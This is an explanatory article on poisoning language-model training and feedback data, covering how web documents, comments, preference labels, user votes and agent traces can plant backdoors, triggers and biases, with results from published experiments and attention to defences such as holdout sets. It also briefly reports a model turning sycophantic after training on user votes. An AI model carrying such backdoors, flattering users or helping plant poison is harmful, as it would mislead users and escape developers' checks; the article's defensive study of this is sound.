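# Poisoned training and feedback data: contributor trust, Sybil attacks and protected holdout sets

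## How outside data and ratings shape a model

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known case to 2006, when the target was software that learned to recognise computer worms. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are much more exposed because their developers train them on documents, example answers and ratings from a great many people, few of whom the developers know. A contributor is anyone whose document, label or rating can enter training, such as a paid annotator, a user of the product or the owner of a website. What a dishonest contributor can do depends first on which stage of training the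 contribution reaches.

### Where outside data enters

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects a very large amount of text, much of it from the public web. The developer then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the model is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. There is too much text to read it all. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. They also note that some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a listed domain can change what later downloaders receive. A website owner can therefore contribute training data without dealing with the developer.

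A pretrained model continues text but follows instructions unreliably. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes who supplied the data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential case. Forty contractors, whom OpenAI chose partly by a screening test, wrote demonstration answers, and the fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked rival outputs for 33,000 prompts. Those rankings are preference data, which record which of two answers a person preferred or, in other systems, whether a person approved of a single answer.

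Customers also contributed, writing most of the prompts while trying earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface. OpenAI notified them that it might use their data to train further models, and it took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID.

Live users can also supply the judgements. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the signals that steered training. Some products rely on their users much more heavily. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the maker of the code editor Cursor retrains its coding model on users' responses and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Users do not have to press a rating button, because the company's software converts their ordinary interactions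 into a score. In an earlier post about Tab, a model that suggests the next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, Cursor wrote that its approach was unusual because most other providers train on static datasets or pay labellers, and release a new model every few months.

At either speed, this is a feedback loop. Users rate a deployed model, their ratings train the next version, and then they rate that version.

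### From a rating to a change in behaviour

In the InstructGPT method a person's judgement reaches the language model by way of a second model. This is the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Training fits those numbers to the preference data with a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley-Terry model, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give in this form:

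P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives answer A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. For each recorded choice, training adjusts the rewards to make that choice more probable, and it adjusts them more when the choice was less probable. If A already leads by 2, a vote for B changes the gap about seven times as much as another vote for A would.

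If people judged only one pair of answers, A and B, the gap between the two rewards would settle at the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes. Nine votes to one would put A ahead by 2.2, and eight more votes for B would erase the lead. A real reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so votes on one pair also change the rewards of similar answers to other prompts.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model keeps the text from degenerating as training raises the reward. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. A bad label can therefore do harm well beyond the answer it was attached to, because the reward model uses what it learned from that label to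 score answers that no person has looked at.

Direct methods leave the reward model out. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) still needs pairs and keeps the formula above, but it replaces the learned reward with a quantity that comes from the language model itself:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The model in training gives answer y probability π(y), the starting model gives it probability π_ref(y), and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from the starting model. Raising A's reward above B's means making the model more likely to write A, relative to B, than it was at the start.

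Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also does not need pairs of answers. Each record holds one prompt, one answer and one mark, good or bad. Training compares how much the answer's probability has risen with a baseline, the model's average drift from its starting point, then raises that probability if the mark was good and lowers it if the mark was bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion weights, and they argue that good-or-bad marks are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons. A thumbs-up in a chat window is one such mark, and KTO uses it to adjust the probability of that answer directly, without a reward model.

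### What counts as poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Poisoning differs from honest error in intent. An annotator who misreads an answer, or a user who approves of insecure code because it ran, also adds a bad record to the data, and the formulas above treat that record the same way as an attacker's. NIST's taxonomy does not cover such non-adversarial flaws.

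Honest mistakes in feedback can still do serious harm. OpenAI began to withdraw its April 2025 update within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic, and it listed a new training signal based on users' votes as one likely cause. Its account doesn't mention an attacker. Honest mistakes may also lean in one direction, but an attacker can coordinate bad feedback and adjust it to get past a filter.

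Prompt injection and jailbreaks are often discussed alongside poisoning, but both act on a model that is already running. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, such as a web page that an assistant will open. This works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets around the restrictions on what the model may produce. Unlike these attacks, poisoning changes the model's weights, so it can affect every user of the next version, including those who never see the attacker's text.

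Everyday usage doesn't always separate data poisoning from prompt injection. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* cites, as one example, Microsoft's finding that companies put hidden prompts behind "summarise with AI" buttons so that a user's assistant would favour their brands. Microsoft counted 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. The prompts targeted the assistant's stored memory, not its training, so this looks like prompt injection under NIST's definitions, even though Microsoft's name for it contains the word "poisoning". An attack can also combine categories. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoned training data can plant a phrase that later works as a jailbreak on any request.

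### What attackers want and what they control

Some attackers try to degrade a model on everything until people stop using it, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In an early demonstration, researchers filled spam messages with words typical of legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them started to block good messages. These attacks may need a large share of the training data, and they are the easiest to notice because they usually lower ordinary accuracy figures.

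Targeted poisoning changes one belief or behaviour and leaves the rest unchanged. Attackers did this to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, by submitting many near-copies of one family of ransomware until the service misclassified that family. Such attacks may barely change overall accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues describe them as notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor is even narrower. It is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. Someone has to supply the trigger when the model is in use, so the attacker needs some influence at that point too. The usual measure for both targeted attacks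 and backdoors is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended.

Attackers differ in power as well as purpose. An attacker who writes documents controls their text but not the labels or rankings. Anyone with a website can do this, and it can be effective. ITPro reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. An attacker who chooses labels, such as a dishonest annotator, can reverse preferences. The strongest attackers of this kind also write the answers being compared.

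The weakest attacker is a user who can only send prompts and vote on the answers, which the model always writes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) defined this attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* and found that such a user could still shift a model's behaviour, including towards writing insecure code.

That result does not fit well with a common way of dividing the field. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats pretraining as the stage that outsiders can reach through the web, and says that poisoning any later stage requires access to some later part of the pipeline. But when a developer trains on user votes, an ordinary account provides that access. NIST's list of attacker capabilities also has no separate entry for voters, who have both what it calls query access (the ability to use the model) and a small amount of control over training data.

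### A coding assistant and 100 ratings

Suppose a developer retrains a coding assistant every month on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. One month, 2,000 accounts send five ratings each, for a total of 10,000 honest ratings. An attacker who can add 100 ratings to that month's data wants the assistant to write code that skips a security check, such as a web application's check that whoever requests a file has permission to see it. Programmers who accepted the assistant's suggestions would then ship software with a security hole.

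By the definitions above, this is targeted poisoning by someone who can only submit prompts and votes. It would be a backdoor if the assistant skipped the check only when a particular cue appeared in the request.

The poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, is 100. The poison share, that number as a fraction of all training examples, is 100 out of 10,100, or just under 1%. Most of the honest ratings have nothing to do with file permissions, the subject of the attack. If only 60 of them do, the poisoned ratings outnumber the honest ones on that subject despite their small overall share. But the assistant starts the monthly update with habits from all its earlier training, and 100 ratings may be too few to change them, so we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the attack would work.

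A developer can see which accounts submitted ratings but has to guess who is behind them. If other accounts submit five ratings each, a single account with 100 would be easy to spot because it is twenty times as active. If one person split those 100 ratings evenly across twenty accounts, each account would look like any other.

Jackson and colleagues run each new version through a set of evaluations before release to catch regressions, and the invented developer could do the same. But code without a permission check still runs for a legitimate user, so a test of whether the code works would probably pass it. The developer would have to prompt the model for code that needs a permission check and look for the check. The developer would also have to score the new version against answers the attacker did not influence, which excludes the same month's votes. Ouyang and colleagues took a precaution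 of this kind by splitting their data by user ID, so that nobody whose data was in the training set also appeared in the test set. That works against one account with 100 ratings but may not work against twenty accounts, since some could fall on each side of the split.

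## Poisoned training documents

An attacker who poisons training documents has to get text through the crawlers and filters used to build a training corpus, and enough of it to change the model's behaviour. Until 2025, research on pretraining mostly measured this amount as a percentage of the corpus, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. Newer experiments suggest that a few hundred documents are enough to produce some behaviours, at every corpus size tested.

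### Getting text into a corpus

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to place chosen content in a dataset without guessing which pages a crawler will visit. In one, called split-view poisoning, the outsider buys a domain that is already on the dataset's list of web addresses, as in the previous section. Such domains come up for sale when their owners stop paying for them.

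The datasets in the study paired the web addresses of images with captions, and an attacker could change the image but not the caption. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, for $60 a year. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six lapsed domains from each of ten and returned an error to every request. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of the target image in 60% of cases.

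Frontrunning poisoning exploits datasets that copy a site on a schedule. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any vandalism present when a page is copied. Because Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, an attacker could estimate when an article would be copied and edit it shortly before. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They based the estimate on their predictions of when articles would be copied and on how long editors had taken to undo past edits. Limits on editing and bans on IP addresses would probably keep a real attacker below that figure.

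Both weaknesses have partial remedies. Six of the datasets added cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject any file that has changed. But this also excludes files with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their originals. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot until trusted editors had time to correct it.

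Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, and an attacker may be able to write on those without owning them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections. They posted nothing on live sites and instead swapped comments inside stored copies of crawled pages, then put the pages through the steps that developers use to prepare training data. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus is the product of the three:

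0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try to poison between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. They ruled out web advertisements as a route because the text that crawlers extract doesn't include them.

### The 250-document experiment

The target of 250 pages comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the joint study mentioned in the previous section. Its pretraining poisoning experiments were the largest up to that time.

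The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

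Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, a short made-up tag, and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to cause a denial of service, making the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when each successive token is hard to predict, and treated a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as noticeable damage to the text.

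The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

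Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They trained it into a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Across runs with poison shares from 0.1% to 5%, models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. When poisoned examples made up a large part of a batch (the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights), the attack required more of them, perhaps because the same number of examples then produced fewer separate adjustments.

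The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the attack had a more harmful goal. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when the trigger followed the request. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The German backdoor's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

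Other training choices changed these thresholds considerably. When the team varied the learning rate, which sets how far each batch shifts the weights, the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 20 to 90. The order of the training data also mattered. In Llama, a backdoor from poison at the start of fine-tuning faded almost completely after 100,000 clean examples.

### Why the count may matter more than the share

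An attacker who needed to supply 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus would have to produce 260 million tokens, about 600 times as much text as the 250 documents held, and would need even more for each larger model. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus helps the attacker, because it draws on more of the web and offers more places to put those documents.

Souly and colleagues suggest that as models grow, the diluting effect of extra clean data is offset by larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples. That can't be the whole explanation, since extra clean data made little difference even when the model stayed the same size. The rarity of the trigger probably matters too. Clean documents almost never contain it, so training on them does little to undo what the model has learned to produce after it.

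For the GPT-3.5 Turbo runs, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), where n is the total number of fine-tuning examples and β is the poison count:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the outer exponent by a tenth, which pushes the success rate towards 1. The size of the dataset has a much weaker effect. With these rounded constants, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to get the same success rate in a dataset of 100,000 examples as in one of 1,000. The team cautions that many other formulas would fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to datasets far outside the range they tested.

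The argument from rarity also suggests that the finding might not hold for poison without a trigger, such as documents meant to change a model's general opinion of a company. Honest documents about the company would then counteract the poison, much as honest votes on a pair of answers do, so the poison's share of the text on that subject should matter again. Souly and colleagues tested only behaviours with a trigger. A later section discusses whether a small number of poisoned user ratings is enough to have an effect.

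*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the planted behaviour was producing gibberish, which is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model was far smaller than frontier models. It concludes that the result makes poisoning of real data pipelines more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a complex data-theft behaviour in a frontier model. That seems right, and Souly and colleagues themselves leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

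Document length matters too. The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 comments would carry about a thirtieth as much poison as 250 of those documents. Their estimate of the attacker's effort uses the threshold of 250 without adjusting for length, so it may well be too low. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

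### Whether later training removes the poison

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives realistic fine-tuning and preference training after pretraining. They did simulate such training for the German backdoor by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and in Pythia the attack success rate fell almost to zero. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour. Safety training similarly opposes compliance with harmful requests, but a developer is unlikely to train against a behaviour nobody has thought of.

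Earlier work had tested survival directly. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with a poison share of 0.1%, and then put them through clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They tried four attacks:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Measurable effect after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
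| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the private text in its prompt | Yes | Yes, and more in larger models |
| Preferring one product, or one false fact, over the alternative | No | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |

The gibberish attack also survived at a poisoned share of 0.001%, or a million tokens. The last attack, which aimed at unsafe compliance, failed: Zhang and colleagues found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. They suspected that models with so little training might be unable to learn a pattern that complex. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) mistakenly lists unsafe compliance among the study's effects that can survive later training.

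*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, reports that a seriously harmful behaviour can survive later training on clean data. The researchers trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of data, 0.1% of it poisoned. The poison was meant to make the finished agent download a script from an attacker's server and run it when the trigger appeared. The researchers then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

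One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. With it, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. This measure favors the attacker, because a success rate as low as 8% per attempt could produce the same figure. A trigger made of rare characters reached only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models, a problem that a later section examines.

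The attack was stronger in larger models, rising from 13.1% in the smallest to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the largest. In the largest model, it still worked some of the time when poisoned text made up 0.0005% of the training tokens. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250-document experiment. This result supports the earlier finding, which is encouraging for an attacker, but it doesn't replicate it. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the amount of poisoned text and its share of the training data rose and fell together. The same is true of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained.

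Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size when they planted an opinion. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and the model with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. It is therefore too early to conclude that larger models generally retain poison better. The two experiments differ in the behaviour, the trigger, the later training and the measure of success, any of which could explain the opposite results.

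The results suggest that later training is most effective when it happens to contradict what the attacker planted. Safety training contradicts compliance with harmful requests, but ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't contain the attacker's tag, so it doesn't show the model how to respond to it. Enough unrelated training can also weaken a backdoor, as it did in Llama, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor is gone.

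### Poisoned agent traces

Developers also train agents on traces, which record what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. Collecting traces from people is expensive, so a developer may let a strong model work through many tasks and then fine-tune a smaller model on its traces. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) used poisoned traces to plant a backdoor that made an agent send private information to an outside server. They tested the backdoor on the standard benchmarks τ-Bench, where the agent handles customer requests with software tools, and WebArena, where it operates websites.

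The attack had a sharp threshold on τ-Bench. With about 4,000 clean traces, adding 40 poisoned ones had no effect and adding 80 produced a 1% attack success rate, but adding 100 produced 97%. On WebArena, with 45,000 clean samples, 225 poisoned samples was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 produced a 99% success rate. These counts are in the same range as those of Souly and colleagues. However, Boisvert and colleagues did not hold the number of poisoned samples fixed while varying the amount of clean data, so their results alone don't show that the number of poisoned samples matters rather than their proportion.

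An attacker may be able to poison the traces without having access to them. In what the study calls environment poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The strong model follows them while it collects traces, and its mistakes become training examples for the smaller model. A prompt injection that would normally affect one session thus changes another model's weights. After fine-tuning, the hidden instructions worked on the smaller model 100% of the time on τ-Bench, up from 17%, and 92% of the time on WebArena, up from 41%.

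Boisvert and colleagues screened the data from the poisoned environments with four guardrail models, which are trained to flag harmful content. The best one caught 69% of the poisoned web traces with no false alarms, but it would have left more than 370 in the dataset. The other three caught 7% or less.

Later clean training did not remove the backdoor. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench, where the team fine-tuned poisoned models on up to 5,000 clean samples, and at 100% on WebArena, where they used a cleaned version of the original data. The starting models had been trained on heavily poisoned datasets (50% poisoned on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena), so a backdoor from 100 traces might be easier to remove. The amount of clean training was also small compared with the 100,000 examples that erased the Llama backdoor.

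A further test started from a more realistic poisoned share of 5% and used reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. After three rounds, the agent's task completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, so this training would not have discouraged it from leaking data while finishing the task, even if the trigger had appeared.

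### Attempts outside the laboratory

To see whether anyone had already used lapsed domains to poison a dataset, Carlini and colleagues checked two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found no malicious case. Since then, at least two campaigns have drawn attention as attempts to influence AI models through the web. For each campaign, the organisers' aims, what chatbots find when they search the web, and any change in a model's weights need separate evidence.

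Poison Fountain openly aims to make AI models worse. The Register reported in January 2026 that the project's anonymous organisers were asking website owners to link to pages of subtly faulty code, so that AI companies' crawlers would collect it. The 250-document result offers the project only limited support, because that experiment did not test whether poisoning lowers a model's general ability, and faulty code without a trigger has to compete with all the sound code in the corpus. The pages must also survive filtering, as Graf and colleagues showed for comments. Counting participating sites or crawler visits would measure the project's reach, but not whether any model had learned from the code.

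The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suggested in 2025 that they might be intended for AI crawlers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Some answers linked to the network's articles, which suggests that the chatbots found those pages through a web search while answering. This requires no change to a chatbot's weights.

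Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their tests of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly on subjects that more reliable sources had hardly covered. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between the two audits. Both examined only the chatbots' answers, which can't show whether a claim came from training or from a web search. Establishing an effect on weights would require comparing models trained with and without the network's pages, with web search switched off.

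## Poisoned preference labels

An attacker who controls preference labels can poison the data directly, without hiding text on a web page and hoping that a crawler collects it. A dishonest annotator can mark the worse of two answers as the better one, which researchers call a label flip. Someone who contributes to a public preference dataset can also inject whole records, writing the prompt, both answers and the label. Attackers who can only send prompts and vote on the model's answers have less control, and a later section covers them.

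### How bad votes change the reward

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that best fits a set of votes on one pair is the natural logarithm of their ratio:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(votes for A / votes for B)

Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer A to B. The estimated gap is ln(80/20) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If an attacker adds 30 votes for B, the count becomes 80 to 50 and the gap falls to ln(80/50), or about 0.47. Adding 60 votes instead of 30 would erase the gap. An attacker who can flip existing labels needs only 30 flips to produce a tie, because each flip removes a vote from A and gives one to B.

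Narrowing the gap from 1.39 to 0.47 may change the finished model very little. If DPO fits these votes exactly, it multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.1, the larger gap multiplies the odds by about a million and the smaller one by about 110, so the model strongly favours A either way. But if the attacker adds 80 votes, leaving 80 for A and 100 for B, training divides the odds by about nine. A developer who watches only the model's output might therefore see no sign of the attack until the honest majority is almost gone.

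### Why rarely rated subjects are easier to capture

The developer of the coding assistant from the first section might collect comparisons instead of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 honest comparisons concern file permissions, and that they favour the safe answer by the same four to one, or 48 to 12. An attacker needs 36 votes to erase that lead. With 100, the unsafe answer wins by 112 to 48. If all 10,000 comparisons had concerned file permissions, the same 100 votes would have cut the log-odds in favour of the safe answer only from 1.39 to 1.34.

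The other 9,940 comparisons don't appear in this calculation, but in a real reward model they have some effect because every prompt shares the same weights. A simple reward model might score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Each label then moves the weights along the difference between the two answers' features, so it affects the score gap for another pair only if that pair's features differ in a similar way. Honest labels on password handling might therefore protect scoring on file permissions a little, but labels on the wording of poems would hardly help.

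### Poison that stopped at the reward model

Researchers began testing such attacks on language models in 2023. In an early attack called RankPoison, Wang and colleagues flipped selected labels so that the reward model favoured longer answers, and the finished model wrote longer ones.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, had the more dangerous goal of creating a trigger word that would make a chat model comply with any harmful request. Their attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and ranks the model's answers but can't write the answers. The attacker adds the trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen the more harmless answer, then training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights on the result.

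A clean 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer answer the higher reward in 73% of test pairs. After training on data that included 212 poisoned conversations (0.5% of the total), it did so in only 42.5% of pairs when the trigger was present. Without the trigger it did so in 74.5%, so an ordinary test that lacked the trigger would not have revealed the poisoning.

But at this poison share the finished chat model still behaved safely. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared in the chat model only when the share reached 5%, or about 2,100 conversations. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker can neither write nor label answers in the reinforcement learning stage. A corrupted reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model happens to write one, and it favors such answers only when the prompt contains the trigger. More poison strengthens this preference and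 puts more prompts with the trigger into the training. A second pass over the prompts made the attack work at 3%, though less well than one pass at 5%.

This experiment favoured the attacker by using the same prompts for both the reward model and reinforcement learning. A developer who used fresh prompts for reinforcement learning would remove the trigger from that stage. The dataset also relied on the same annotator to write each prompt and rank its answers. If a different person did the ranking, an attacker would find it harder to pair the trigger with a false label.

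Limiting the poison to prompts about murder also lowered the necessary share to 3%, although the backdoor then spread poorly to other harmful topics. This fits the argument about narrow subjects but doesn't test it directly. The trigger already set the poisoned labels apart from honest labels about murder, so the attack may have needed less poison because its examples were concentrated rather than because honest ones were scarce.

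### When the attacker also writes the answers

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who injects complete records and uses no trigger. The attacker wants a model to mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or Shell, in a positive or negative light. The researchers added 3,500 pairs (1%) to Stanford Human Preferences, whose labels come from Reddit votes, and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to Anthropic's helpfulness data. In most of the added pairs, a fluent answer that mentioned the name was labelled as better than an answer that honest raters had rejected. Other pairs taught the reward model to penalise mentions with the wrong sentiment.

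The reinforcement learning method was best-of-N training. The language model generated 32 answers to each prompt and was then trained on the one the reward model scored highest. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset. Success meant that mentions kept rising and reached at least 10% of answers. In ten of the 12 positive cases, at least 95% of answers contained the planted praise. Negative opinions were harder to plant, and in five cases they appeared in no more than 3% of answers.

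The failed attacks again show that corrupting the reward model is not always enough. In nearly every successful attack, the reward model scored the planted answer above the original winner at least 82.8% of the time. The language model's initial outputs also mattered, because best-of-N can only select from what the model writes. Every attack succeeded when more than 5.3% of the language model's samples already contained the planted mention before best-of-N training. If each of 32 samples independently had a 5.3% chance of containing the mention, about 82% of prompts would give the reward model at least one sample with it, compared with about 28% if the chance were 1%.

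Here the attacker had also poisoned the fine-tuning data to raise that starting frequency. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned model's answers, it rarely picked answers with planted mentions until most of the answers contained them. They therefore recommend training the reward model and the fine-tuned model on data from different sources, so that a single contributor can't poison both.

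Their results also support the argument about rare subjects. The attack used no trigger to separate the poison from the honest data, yet 1% was often enough, probably because few honest comparisons depended on whether an answer praised an oil company. The attack was not subtle, however. Some models praised the chosen name in reply to almost every prompt, even unrelated ones, and users would soon notice.

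### Attacks on DPO

DPO trains directly on the answers in the dataset, whether or not the model would write similar ones, which removes the obstacle Rando and Tramèr found. Pathmanathan and colleagues examined DPO poisoning in 2024, and *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 22 open models with up to 32 billion weights.

In one of their attacks, 3% of the pairs contained a trigger in the prompt and a target name, such as Tesla or Starbucks, in the winning answer. They measured how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the name than a clean model did. The average increase ranged from less than 1 percentage point in one model to 82 in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen 2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi 1.5 family, so size did not explain the difference.

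The effect depended heavily on the trigger. Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla 6 points more often when the trigger was an ordinary question at the end of the prompt, 7 points more often when it was the word "please", and 97 points more often when it was an out-of-place word. This matches the previous section's point about rare triggers. Some triggers also worked beyond their exact wording. Models that learned to give unhelpful answers when a prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025 did the same for 2026 and 2027, but not for 2020 or 2021.

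Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to the frequency f of the planted name. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla it was:

ln f = 143r − 7.4

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. The formula doesn't support that very well. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, but the frequency starts at only 0.06%, so a poison share of 0.1% raises it to only about 0.07%. On these figures, this attack does little until the attacker controls a few per cent of the labels.

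### How many labels an attacker needs

The experiments so far chose most of their poisoned examples at random or by simple rules. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, asked how few labels an attacker could flip by choosing them well. Their analysis covers log-linear models, in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed list of features. Let v be the difference in features between the preferred and rejected answers in a comparison, and let p be the probability that the model currently assigns to the recorded preference. Then:

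- The honest label pushes the weights by β(1 − p) in the direction of v.
- The flipped label pushes them by βp in the opposite direction.

The two differ by βv for every value of p. An attacker who knows the features and the whole dataset can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training begins, then look for a set of flips whose combined effect cancels the honest labels' pull away from the model the attacker wants. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but Yang and colleagues show that approximate methods can find good ones.

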